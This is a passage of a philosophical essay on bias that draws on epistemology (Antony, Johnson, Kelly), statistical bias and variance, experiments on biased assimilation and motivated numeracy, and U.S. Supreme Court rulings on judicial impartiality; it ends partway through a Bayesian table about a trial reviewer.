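The paradox seems to leave a choice between demanding pure impartiality, which nobody can achieve, and accepting what *The bias paradox* calls an "anything goes" relativism. That paper argues that anyone who gives up on absolute neutrality faces the same choice, feminist or not. Philosophers have tried several ways out. *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006) looks for one in contextualism about justification, roughly the view that the standards for a justified belief vary with the context. It applies this view to the philosopher Sandra Harding's claims that all scientific knowledge is socially situated and that people in unprivileged positions are likely to have less distorted perspectives.

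Antony keeps truth as an ideal but rejects the ideal of a mind without leanings, which she calls "Dragnet Objectivity" after a television policeman who wanted only the facts from witnesses. She says that people who achieved it would know less than they do now. She thinks the same mental habits can produce both good and bad biases, and that the bad ones are operating in the wrong environment.

Antony's main example is the habit of supposing that the members of a category share a hidden nature. This habit is useful for dealing with animals. Most adults accept that ticks carry Lyme disease, though only a tiny fraction of ticks do, and anyone who avoids ticks on that basis loses very little. But the same habit can lead people to form a belief about everyone of a religion from the crimes of a few. Antony cites white Americans' attitudes toward Muslims after the attacks of September 11, 2001. She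 adds that white, non-Muslim men have committed a disproportionate share of politically motivated violence in the United States.

Antony can therefore condemn Mr. T because his bias leads away from the truth about applicants like Mary. A skeptic will answer that finding this out takes more evidence, and that interpreting the evidence takes more biases. Antony follows Quine in starting from the fact that people know things, so she has little to offer someone who doubts it. But the skeptic's point doesn't excuse Mr. T. A person who wonders whether a shaded circle is a bump can touch the page, and touch doesn't depend on any assumption about overhead light. Admissions officers could likewise follow the women that other programs accepted and see how they did. Such checks can involve other biases, as long as they don't rely on the one being tested.

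### Can the environment take all the blame?

Antony's answer works well for Egan, because the environment that misled Egan was the published record. It also works for the deep-sea creature, which would misjudge shadows on land even though its eyes have no defect.

Accurate stereotypes are a harder case. In a 2016 paper that Johnson discusses, Antony proposes checking whether the property a person uses as a marker really correlates with the property she wants to know about, and then asking why. Being a man does correlate with being a philosopher, for example, probably because of a history of discrimination. Where the correlation is real, Antony finds no fault in the inference as reasoning, but she thinks people should change the unjust conditions that produced the correlation.

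Johnson thinks this excuses some people too easily. Suppose it is true that women apologize often. One man expects apologies from women because he believes they are submissive by nature, and another because he believes social pressure has taught them to defer. They will make the same predictions and be right equally often. Johnson thinks the first man still reasons badly, because his predictions depend on a false assumption about why women apologize.

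That seems right, and the fault would show as soon as conditions changed, since he would still expect apologies from women who had grown up without the pressure. Antony could reply that a change of conditions is a change of environment, and that this is how a good bias turns bad. But if "environment" includes conditions that don't exist yet, almost any bias is good in some environments and bad in others. Anyone assessing a bias then has to say which environments count, and how much a person should know about the one she is in.

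Antony makes an exception for biases toward what one wants to be true. These lack the justification that useful biases have, because nothing in the world constrains them. She says that tobacco companies shouldn't pay for research on the effects of smoking, and she objects to the fact that the official in charge of Ohio's election policy in 2004 was also an honorary co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign in the state. For Antony, objectivity means having no stake in an inquiry's outcome. Since people often have a stake, she wants inquirers with different interests, so that no single interest controls the result.

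Antony's claim that the problem lies with the environment is plausible for habits of generalizing, but her own treatment of wishful thinking shows a large exception. A prince whose courtiers hurried to make all his wishes come true would live in the perfect environment for wishful thinking. His wishful beliefs would usually be accurate, but he would still be reasoning badly.

### Does bias always settle an open question?

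Kelly's main objection to the functional account, in *In Defense of Bias*, is that underdetermination is the wrong way to understand many typical biases. Suppose twenty large trials of this remedy have all failed, and a reviewer who owns shares in the company writes that it works. She contradicted clear evidence, so it would be odd to say that her shares helped her choose between equally good answers.

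Johnson could insist that the case does involve underdetermination, since twenty failures are logically consistent with a remedy that works. All twenty might have been flukes. But this uses the word in Quine's very broad sense, in which every conclusion from experience is underdetermined, including those of careful reviewers, so it doesn't distinguish the shareholder from anyone else. Johnson also describes biases more narrowly, as guiding people toward some conclusions "when they all equally fit the evidence". That isn't the shareholder's situation, unless "fit" means only logical consistency.

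A better reply is that the failed trials count against the remedy only for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past, so even the feeling that the evidence "points one way" depends on a bias in Johnson's sense. On this view, the shareholder has let a worse bias override the usual one. This is coherent, but Johnson then needs a standard for judging one bias worse than another, such as the one Kelly's account begins with.

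Johnson raises a version of the problem in an endnote and credits Kelly with the concern. She grants that status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and confirmation bias, a tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, "might seem odd" as responses to equally good alternatives. She suggests that even when the evidence settles a question, the bias probably evolved from capacities for dealing with questions that the evidence didn't settle. Things can keep a function that they fail to perform, as a stuck thermostat does. But Johnson admits that it is hard to say which problem each bias evolved to solve, and this explanation seems especially far-fetched for the shareholder's wish for money.

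The functional account does better with harmless biases. Johnson points out that Kelly's own example, the donkey between two identical bales of hay, is a case of underdetermination, since nothing about the bales settles which one to choose. In her 2025 commentary on Kelly's book, which PhilPeople summarizes, she argues that her account explains bias more comprehensively. It does seem to explain the donkey and the shaded circles better, but it explains the shareholder poorly, and the shareholder's case is much closer to what people mean when they complain of bias.

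### When a biased rule is more accurate

Statisticians have their own neutral sense of the word, and theirs comes with a formula. An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into a guess about a whole population. As Hahn and Harris explain, its bias is the difference between its average value over all the samples one might draw and the true value:

bias = E(estimator) − true value

Here E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. Bias in this sense belongs to the rule, and a single guess can be far off even if the rule is unbiased. Statisticians commonly measure accuracy by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distance between the guess and the truth. It has two parts:

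mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is the average squared difference between the guesses and their own average, so it measures how much the guesses vary from sample to sample. The formula holds because each miss is the sum of two differences, one between the guess and the rule's average guess and the other between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because the differences between the guesses and their average cancel out. A rule with a small bias can therefore be more accurate on average than an unbiased rule if its guesses vary less.

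Hahn and Harris illustrate this with the share of a population that will catch a disease. The obvious rule is to use the proportion in the sample, which is unbiased. Their alternative starts from a prior that treats every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then updates on the sample. It gives (successes + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the size of the sample and a "success" is a person who catches the disease. This amounts to adding two imaginary people to the sample, one who catches it and one who doesn't. If nobody in a sample of five catches the disease, the sample proportion is 0 and the alternative rule gives 1/7, or about 14 percent. For samples of five, the two rules compare as follows:

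| True proportion | Mean squared error of the sample proportion | Bias of the alternative rule | Mean squared error of the alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0095 | +0.129 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.0255 |
| 0.7 | 0.042 | −0.057 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | −0.114 | 0.022 |
| Average over all values | 0.033 | 0 | 0.024 |

When the true value is 0.5, the alternative rule has no bias, because it pulls guesses toward the middle and the truth is already there. At 0.7 it is biased but still considerably more accurate than the sample proportion. Its error is smaller for every true value between about 0.13 and 0.87. Averaged over all true values, a typical miss (the root mean squared error) is about 15 percentage points for the alternative rule and 18 for the unbiased sample proportion.

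The unbiased rule is more accurate when the true proportion is near 0 or 100 percent, as it is for the remedies. An editor who picked five of the hundred earlier trials at random would have a 77 percent chance of drawing five failures. From those, the biased rule would estimate that 14 percent of such remedies work. The true figure is 5 percent, so the sample proportion of zero would be closer. Pulling estimates toward the middle makes them more accurate for ordinary proportions but less accurate for rare successes, much as Antony would expect.

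Reducing bias can also increase variance. Hahn and Harris describe a 1992 experiment in which researchers trained artificial neural networks of different sizes on 200 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 600 others. The small networks had high bias and low variance because they could represent only a limited range of patterns, while the large ones had low bias and high variance because they fitted the peculiarities of whichever images they had trained on. Hahn and Harris describe a completely biased learner as "oblivious to the data", whereas a learner at the other extreme is so sensitive to its sample that it can't generalize. The trade-off between bias and variance depends on the problem and on how one measures success. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses it to defend quick rules of thumb that other psychologists treat as sources of error.

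A leaning is not a fault in itself, but calling Boyd's leaning neutral doesn't show that it is acceptable. His trust in the earlier trials and his possible hatred of the company could both tilt him toward the same answer, so we need a further standard to explain why only one of them is objectionable. Antony's standards are truth and having no stake in the outcome, while statisticians often use squared error. Anyone who proposes such a standard has to defend it, as Kelly has to defend his norms. The neutral sense of bias helps even less with Ames, because the researchers' plan named their measure in advance. That left no open question for a leaning to settle, and she still misreported the measure.

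## Distorting the particulars of a case

Francis Bacon, in *The New Organon* (1620), wrote that human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, "draws all things else to support and agree with it". He thought people do this even when there are more and weightier examples on the other side, which they either overlook or set aside by finding some distinction.

Bacon illustrates this with a man visiting a temple. His hosts showed him pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and then survived a shipwreck, and asked whether he now admitted the gods' power. He asked where the pictures were of those who had drowned after making their vows. (The story comes from Cicero and the man was Diagoras, known as the atheist, according to a note in the James Lind Library's edition of *Novum organum scientiarum*.)

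The pictures in the temple could all have been accurate, showing people who had made vows and survived. But a visitor who took them as a fair record of what happens to people who make vows would conclude that vows work, no matter how many others had made vows and drowned.

### How reviewers can distort a trial

A person distorts the particulars of a case by misreporting, selecting or misweighing its facts so that they fit a conclusion. If Ames did more than mix up two documents, she distorted the trial of the remedy by writing something false about it. Other reviewers who want the remedy to fail could distort the trial without writing anything false, by selecting or misweighing its facts.

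One of them reports that three patients on the remedy had headaches but doesn't mention that three on the placebo did too. Another reports everything but dismisses the positive result because the trial had only forty patients, although last month she relied on an equally small trial with a negative result. A third telephones only the patients who dropped out of the trial to ask how they are doing. He records their answers faithfully, but he has chosen people who were likely to be disappointed.

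All these reviewers treat a fact differently depending on which conclusion it supports. A reviewer isn't distorting anything if she leaves out both groups' headaches because the journal allows her only 200 words, or if she distrusts every trial with forty patients, though that second standard may be too strict.

Reviewers can do this without realizing it. The one who dismissed the small trial may have sincerely remembered that small trials are unreliable, though the thought may not have occurred to her last month.

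### True statements that mislead

The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* uses a coin to show how far true statements can mislead. The coin favors either heads or tails by two to one, and the two biases are equally likely at the start. A reporter flips it ten times and says only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

Heads is twice as probable on a coin that favors heads as on one that favors tails, so each head has a likelihood ratio of 2. A trusting listener assumes that the reporter would have mentioned those three flips however they landed, so he multiplies the three ratios together. His odds that the coin favors heads become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 percent.

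Another listener knows that the reporter mentions every head and no tails, so he infers that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so seven tails divide them by 128, leaving odds of 1 to 16, or about 6 percent. Both listeners reasoned correctly from the same true sentence, but they disagree because they made different assumptions about how the reporter chose what to say.

Many readers are in a third position, because they don't know how the reporter chose what to report. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that she picked three flips at random in advance and that she mentioned every head. The report he heard is then almost equally probable with either coin, so his credence that the coin favors heads rises only from 50 to 51 percent. A reporter who might be selecting her facts can therefore make her true statements nearly worthless as evidence, even if she misleads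 no one.

With enough coin flips, a selective reporter can support almost any conclusion. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time will still land tails about a hundred times in ten thousand flips. A trusted reporter who lists only those hundred tails can make the coin look as if it nearly always lands tails.

According to the essay, people who must filter their evidence should tell others how they are doing it. A company's lawyer does this in effect, since everyone expects her to present only one side. This helps less than one might hope, because a judge who hears three good points from her doesn't know how many bad ones she left out. The second listener could work out the seven tails because he knew there had been ten flips.

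Comparing several reporters also helps, provided that they don't all leave out the same things. In another of the essay's models, nine facts bear on a town's public decision. Three please the dominant faction, three please its rivals and three please neither. Anyone who mentions more than one of the rivals' facts for every three of the dominant faction's loses friends and promotions. If different people mention different rival facts, all nine become public, but the rivals' facts get a third as much attention as the others. The essay scores the town's decisions by how evenly the nine facts are heard. An even hearing scores 3.17, this arrangement 3.03, and complete suppression of the rivals' facts 2.58. The essay states that these numbers depend on made-up assumptions, but the model shows how a whole town can get a slanted picture even though everyone tells the truth.

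### Looking only where welcome facts are likely

Selective searching is harder to condemn than selective reporting, because nobody can look everywhere. In the best-known experiment on it, which Hahn and Harris describe, the psychologist Peter Wason asked people in 1960 to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6. They proposed their own sets, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Some participants kept proposing sets that fitted their own guess, although the experiment didn't involve welcome or unwelcome facts. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear that it fits, and won't find out that 1, 2, 50 fits as well.

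Psychologists came to call this confirmation bias, but the participants had no reason to want one rule to be true, and most of them eventually found the right one. Trying sets that fit a guess can also refute it. If the rule had been "numbers below ten", 8, 10, 12 would have done so. Hahn and Harris complain that "confirmation bias" now covers many separate things, including how people remember and evaluate evidence, and point out that searching for evidence needs different standards from evaluating it.

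People often look for information where they expect agreement. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), let participants choose whose arguments to read about gun control and affirmative action, and found that they sought out arguments for their own side. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review later research and report the same general preference in the media people use and the company they keep. The size of the preference varies a lot between studies. People also remember welcome information better, but only slightly.

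These results are difficult to interpret because a biased person may have good reason to look at the other side. Hutmacher and colleagues mention research in which highly prejudiced people paid close attention to information that contradicted their stereotypes so that they could explain it away. What someone chose to read is therefore weak evidence of bias, since reading only one's own side and reading the other side carefully can both be signs of it. For this reason, Hutmacher and colleagues think the clearest evidence comes from how people evaluate information once they see it.

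### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the classic experiment on evaluation in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a student couldn't favor one side's study merely by preferring its method.

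The students first saw only a study's result. They then read about its method and criticisms of it, and rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The table gives the average rating of the study that found deterrence minus the average rating of the study that didn't.

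| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well done | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| How convincing | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |

Both times, each side judged the study that agreed with it to be better. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and the finding has held up well. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats it as well established and examines how it affects people's opinions of experts. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2024 replication in which participants preferred arguments that fitted their beliefs. They also took quality into account, rating good arguments above inconsistent ones and appeals to authority.

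Lord and colleagues drew a second and more famous conclusion, that reading the same mixed evidence drives people further apart. By the end of the experiment, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favorable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents less favorable, by 1.7 points. The details and criticisms seem to have mattered a great deal. After seeing only the result of the unwelcome study, supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading about its methods and what critics said, they reported moving 0.7 points in favor of the death penalty.

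This second conclusion has held up badly. The students were describing how their own opinions had changed, which people may not do well. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the researchers who instead measured opinions before and after found that the two sides had moved apart. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), call genuine polarization "a real but infrequent outcome".

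Guess and Coppock think the original design had a worse problem. Every student read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. In their experiment, they randomly assigned 686 participants to read different pairs of studies. Some read two that found deterrence, some two that found the opposite, and others mixed or inconclusive pairs. People moved toward the evidence they had read, whichever side they started on. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, both supporters and opponents ended up about a point higher after two favorable studies than after two unfavorable ones. Support for the death penalty itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

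So people can call an unwelcome study poor and still let it change their minds a little. The distortion seems to slow people's learning without reversing it, which makes it less alarming than the textbooks suggest. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide individuals who reacted against the evidence, and that people may be more stubborn in a real argument than when they read a dry summary for a survey.

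### Favoring whichever option is ahead

The students already had views on the death penalty when the experiment began. J. Edward Russo and colleagues found a similar distortion in people who started with no opinion. In their experiments from the 1990s, participants chose between two unfamiliar options, such as two restaurants, and read about one feature at a time. After each feature, they rated which option it favored, then said which option was ahead overall. A separate group rated the same features without choosing between the options, which provided a neutral comparison.

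Participants tended to rate each new feature as more favorable to the option that was already ahead. A description of the parking that the neutral group thought slightly better for the second restaurant might look like a tie to someone leaning toward the first. In a 2006 paper, *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, Russo, Carlson and Meloy exploited this tendency by starting with a feature that favored the worse option, which gave it an early lead. Many participants went on to choose that option, even though it was worse by their own standards.

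This is stronger evidence of distortion than the ratings of the death-penalty studies, though the stakes are much lower. Participants could reasonably let the earlier features influence which restaurant they preferred overall. But the researchers also asked them to judge the new feature by itself, and a good menu doesn't make a restaurant's parking any better. Someone who rates the parking higher because of the menu, and then adds the two ratings together, counts the menu twice.

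The experiments also suggest that people can distort the facts of a case without wanting a particular conclusion to be true. Bacon had already written that people may adopt an opinion because others hold it or because they like it, and that even without any such "delight" they are more impressed by examples that fit than by examples that don't.

### Numeracy and gun control

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) used a task with a correct answer. They showed people the results of an invented study of cities that had, or hadn't, banned carrying concealed handguns. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give one version of the numbers:

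| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in about 75 percent of the cities with a ban and in 84 percent of those without, so the cities with a ban did better. Many people conclude instead that bans increase crime, because the largest number is in the top left corner. For other participants, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column labels so that the same numbers supported the opposite answer. Another group saw the same numbers presented as the results of a skin cream trial.

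On the skin cream problem, people who were good with numbers got the answer right more often than people who weren't. On the gun control problem, they did so only when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to protect their side, an idea known as motivated numeracy. If they were right, teaching people more mathematics could make political disputes worse.

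The newest attempts to repeat this finding have mostly failed or given mixed results. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 American adults and found motivated numeracy when they classified people by their prior views on gun control, but not when they classified them by political identity. They had already analyzed data from 429 people when they registered their plan, so this is weaker evidence than if they had registered it in advance. Only about half of the answers were right, no better than guessing. When the researchers drew the numbers as shaded lines instead of printing them in a table, accuracy rose by 75 percent, whether or not the answer suited people's politics.

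Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran the most careful test. Kahan had blamed earlier failed replications on small samples that didn't represent ordinary Americans, so they used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 people, about twice the original number, and confirmed beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. The test covered five disputed topics, including gun control. People who were better with numbers did better by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, politics made a difference of about 19 percentage points among people with below-average number skills and 2 points among the rest, though this contrast could have been chance.

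Earlier results differ. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people given similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Stagnaro and colleagues list *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) among the studies with mixed results, and count one successful independent replication, in Australia. They count *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) as a failed replication, but Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the effect, though they did not find that highly numerate people were more polarized. The disagreement is partly about which result should count as the effect.

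Stagnaro and colleagues still found that, across all five topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. One explanation is that people who couldn't work out the table guessed whatever they already believed about the policy. That would be a poor way to read a table but not much of an attempt to protect their side. However, when Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what people said they believed about each policy, the effect of politics shrank only to 8.1 points. Guessing doesn't seem to explain all of it, unless the question about beliefs was too crude to capture what people thought.

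### What would the right answer have been?

The table about gun control has a correct reading, but a study has no correct rating, so nobody can say whether a supporter of the death penalty should have given the unwelcome study −1.6 or 2. Hahn and Harris make this complaint about much of the research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants. They think researchers must compare what people do with what they ought to do, not just show that "something goes wrong" now and then.

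They contrast this work with experiments from the 1960s that had such a standard. Participants knew, for example, that one bag held 60 percent red chips and 40 percent blue, and another bag the reverse. They saw chips drawn from one of the bags and said how sure they were which bag it was. Probability theory gives the exact answer. If both bags are equally likely at first and the sample has four more red chips than blue, people should be about 84 percent sure that it came from the mostly red bag. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by too little. This clearly departs from the standard, and the error doesn't come from wanting one bag to be the right one.

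Some of the famous results look less damning by this standard. A supporter of the death penalty who has good grounds for her view may have some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even people who evaluate evidence without bias can move further apart after reading the same mixed set of studies. If so, such a split doesn't prove that either side has misweighed the evidence.

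Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. A committed opponent of gun control both hopes and expects that it fails, so either the hope or the expectation could make her doubt a study's evidence that it works. To show that reasoning is motivated, researchers have to separate the two. They should also say which view of rationality they accept, because an experiment can show how people judge evidence but not how they ought to. One view is that people should judge new evidence in light of everything they already believe, and the other is that they should judge a study's quality the same way whatever its results.

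Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that partly meets these demands. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study, some of them without knowing its result. Wishes and prior beliefs both influenced the ratings. One could still object that people may believe a policy works because they support it, or the reverse, so measuring the two separately may not fully disentangle them. But hiding the result provides a comparison that the 1979 experiment lacked. If people rate the methods differently once they know the result, researchers can see how much the result contributed, even without knowing whether the policy works.

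The same reviewers say people also weigh evidence selectively by changing the standard of comparison. Someone may compare a politician she dislikes with how politicians should behave, and one she likes with how politicians usually behave. Each comparison is reasonable, so an observer who heard only one would have nothing to object to.

### Why distortion is the clearest case of bias

People who disagree about whether the remedy works can still read the researchers' plan and agree that Ames was wrong about the measure. Few other accusations of bias are so easy to separate from the dispute that led to them.

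The accusation also doesn't depend on which account of bias is right. Hardly anyone would defend a reviewer who described the plan to fit the conclusion she wanted, and the functional account doesn't excuse her either. Even people who think Boyd was entitled to bring in the hundred earlier trials can agree that Ames should not have changed the facts of the new one.

Distorted facts can also prevent evidence from correcting a mistaken opinion. Suppose Boyd starts with a 5 percent credence that this remedy works, and it is in fact one of the few that do. If each positive trial has a likelihood ratio of 4, one trial raises his credence to about 17 percent, and three independent trials raise it to about 77 percent. His low opinion delays him, but accurate reports will eventually correct it. Now suppose he relies on Ames, who falsely tells him each time that the researchers chose their measure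 after seeing the results, so he gives the trials no weight. His credence will stay at 5 percent however many trials there are, even though he reasons correctly from what Ames tells him.

The reviewer who dismissed the small positive trial is harder to accuse than Ames, because the trial was small and her report contains nothing untrue. The company has to find last month's report, in which she relied on a negative trial of the same size, and ask her whether she had any reason for treating the two differently.

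## Holding an opinion

The reviewer who relied on last month's negative trial and dismissed this month's positive one may be able to justify her choice to the company. If she already had solid grounds for thinking that such remedies fail, the positive result was more surprising, and surprising results are more likely to come from mistakes. Whether this is a good reason or an excuse depends on where her opinion came from and how she used it.

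Boyd needs a similar defense. He got the facts of the trial right, so the company can complain only that he had a view before he opened the file. Litigants make the same complaint about judges, and because they can ask a judge to step aside, courts have had to define when holding a view counts as bias.

### A judge with no opinions

In 1972 the people suing the Army in *Laird v. Tatum*, a case about its surveillance of civilians, asked William Rehnquist to withdraw from the case. Rehnquist had just joined the U.S. Supreme Court, and as a Justice Department official he had publicly stated his view of the law on government surveillance. Justices decided such requests for themselves. Rehnquist refused and wrote a memorandum explaining why.

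He pointed out that most Justices join the Court in middle age, and that it would be extraordinary if they had never given an opinion on the Constitution in their earlier careers. Proof that a new Justice's mind was blank on the subject "would be evidence of lack of qualification, not lack of bias."

He also listed predecessors who had stayed on such cases. As a senator, Hugo Black was one of the main authors of a federal law on labor standards, and he later sat in the case that upheld it. Two colleagues did seem to criticize him over another case under the same law, but that was because his former law partner was arguing it. Felix Frankfurter helped to draft a law that restricted court orders against unions, then wrote the Court's opinion in a leading case on what it meant. Robert Jackson had decided a legal question one way as Attorney General and went the other way when it reached him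 as a Justice. (Rehnquist didn't rely on Jackson's change of mind, since a judge has to decide whether to sit before knowing how he will vote.)

Rehnquist's list is the weaker part of his argument, because a long-standing practice can be a bad one. He was also ruling on his own impartiality, and he conceded that fair-minded judges might disagree with him. But his point about qualification is hard to rebut, and it also applies to medicine. A reviewer who had never heard of the hundred earlier trials would have no opinion of the remedy but would be poorly qualified to review it, so the editor should choose someone else.

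Rehnquist did object to a nominee trying to win senators' approval by telling them how he would decide a particular question, because the nominee would then have announced his decision before hearing any argument.

### When the law calls an opinion bias

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a fuller definition in *Liteky v. United States* (1994). Prosecutors had accused several protesters of vandalizing Fort Benning, an Army post, by spilling human blood on its walls. The judge had already convicted one of them, a Catholic priest, after a protest there in 1983. The protesters said the judge had been impatient and hostile at that trial and should have stepped aside. All nine Justices agreed that he could stay on the case.

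Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, began with how people use the word "bias". Nobody, he argued, would call the world's unfavorable opinion of Adolf Hitler biased. "Bias" and "prejudice" refer to an opinion that is "somehow wrongful or inappropriate". The opinion may be undeserved. It may rest on knowledge the person should not have, as when a juror learns of a defendant's earlier crimes from inadmissible evidence. Or it may be excessive, as when a juror properly hears about those crimes but is so inflamed that he will vote guilty "regardless of the facts".

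An opinion can be as strong as the world's opinion of Hitler without being excessive in this sense. The inflamed juror is biased because nothing he hears about the present charge can change his vote. Scalia quoted an earlier judge, Jerome Frank, who wrote that "impartiality is not gullibility." A judge who has heard all the evidence may be "exceedingly ill disposed" toward the defendant without being biased, because the evidence turned him against the defendant.

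Many lower courts had held that a disqualifying bias must come from outside the courtroom. The majority treated the source of an opinion as important but not decisive. A judge who first learns of an obscure religious sect during a trial, and comes to hate everyone in it, is biased even though he learned about it in court. Forming a view of the law by reading scholarly books at home does not make a judge biased. Anthony Kennedy and three other Justices thought the majority still gave too much weight to an opinion's source. They would have asked whether the judge had a hostility that "a fair-minded person could not set aside".

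The statute that the Court was interpreting is stricter about opinions on a single case than about opinions on the law. A judge must step aside if, while working for the government, he "expressed an opinion concerning the merits of the particular case". But this doesn't mean that judges must have no opinion about the particulars. When an appeals court sends a case back, the same judge may hear it again, although he probably remembers very well what he thought of it. He formed that opinion while listening to both sides, whereas a government lawyer forms his while working for one. (Judges must also step aside whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", so having to withdraw doesn't prove that a judge was biased.)

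### What impartiality requires

Minnesota elects its judges, but its rules forbade candidates to announce their views on disputed legal or political issues. In *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four. The rule's defenders had said that it kept judges impartial, and Scalia, again writing for the majority, complained that nobody had defined "impartial".

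Scalia wrote that an impartial judge, in the usual sense of the word, has no bias for or against either party. A judge with a known view on a legal question will probably rule against whoever argues the opposite, but "[a]ny party taking that position is just as likely to lose." The word could also mean having no preconceptions about the law, but Scalia relied on Rehnquist's memorandum to argue that such judges are nearly impossible to find and wouldn't be desirable anyway. Or it could mean being open-minded, in which case a judge may have firm views but listens to the other side and might change her mind, so each side has some chance of persuading her, though not an equal chance.

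The Court didn't decide whether a state may insist on openmindedness, because it didn't believe that this was the purpose of Minnesota's rule. The rule let a lawyer give his opinion of same-sex marriage laws until the day before he became a candidate, and again as a judge after the election. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, worried that a judge who had campaigned on a view might lose his seat if he abandoned it. Her worry is about the judge's stake in the outcome. Antony would share it, and it would remain even if the view were correct. Scalia replied that elected judges can always lose their seats over unpopular rulings, whatever they said as candidates.

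Some statements that sound like views are closer to taking sides. John Paul Stevens, another dissenter, imagined a candidate who boasts of never having overturned a rape conviction. Scalia granted that this might well show bias against a party. In *Liteky*, he had compared a juror who always votes for insurance companies with one who always votes for whichever side the contract supports. If the contracts always supported the companies, both jurors would vote the same way, but only the first would be partial.

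Boyd is impartial in the usual sense if he would be equally doubtful of any company's remedy of this kind. To be open-minded, he must start with a credence above 0, because no likelihood ratio can raise a credence of 0, and he must let the evidence change it. If he starts at 0.05, the company can still convince him, but it will need strong evidence.

### The judge and the witness

Kelly thinks whether a belief makes someone biased can depend on the person's role. Public Discourse describes his example of Frieda, who is sure that a defendant is guilty. She counts as biased if she is the judge and is sure before the trial begins, but not if she is a witness who is sure because she saw him commit the crime.

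Suppose Frieda the judge also saw the crime. Her belief is as well founded as the witness's, but federal law still requires her to step aside because she has "personal knowledge of disputed evidentiary facts." The defendant's lawyer can cross-examine a witness about the lighting and her eyesight but can't cross-examine the judge. It would be odd to say that Frieda reasons worse as a judge than as a witness, but a judge, unlike a witness, has to decide on evidence that both sides have been able to challenge.

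Whether people are expected to favor someone can depend on their role in the same way. In an example from the same review, a mother who can save only one of two drowning children chooses a stranger's son over her own daughter because the boy has better prospects. Most people would find her callous, but not a lifeguard who made the same choice.

How Boyd should use his opinion likewise depends on his job. If the editor asks whether the remedy works, Boyd should use everything he knows, including the earlier trials. If he were measuring the patients' symptoms, he should keep his opinion out of the measurements, or he would spoil evidence that everyone else needs. An editor who combines several reviewers' estimates also has to know which ones already include the earlier trials, or she may count those trials several times.

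People tend to treat holding an opinion as bias only when they disagree with the opinion. The philosopher who wrote the Public Discourse review opposes abortion, and a colleague who supported abortion rights once told him she was puzzled about how he could teach the subject fairly. He asked whether she would be just as puzzled about a teacher who agreed with her. She said that was different and went back to her office.

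### Why an unwelcome result is suspicious

Suppose Boyd's prior probability that the remedy works is 5 percent. He also knows that trials can have flaws that don't appear in the report, such as a nurse having accidentally revealed who was getting the placebo. He puts the chance of a serious flaw at 30 percent, whether or not the remedy works. A sound trial comes out positive 80 percent of the time if the remedy works and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. A flawed trial comes out positive half the time either way.

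There are four possibilities. Multiplying each one's probability before the trial by the probability of a positive result gives the last column.

| | Probability before the trial | Probability of a positive result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trial, remedy works | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.80 | 0.0280 |
| Sound trial, remedy doesn't work | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.05 | 0.03325 |
| Flawed trial, remedy works | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.0075 |
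| Flawed trial, remedy doesn't work | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.50 | 0.1425 |
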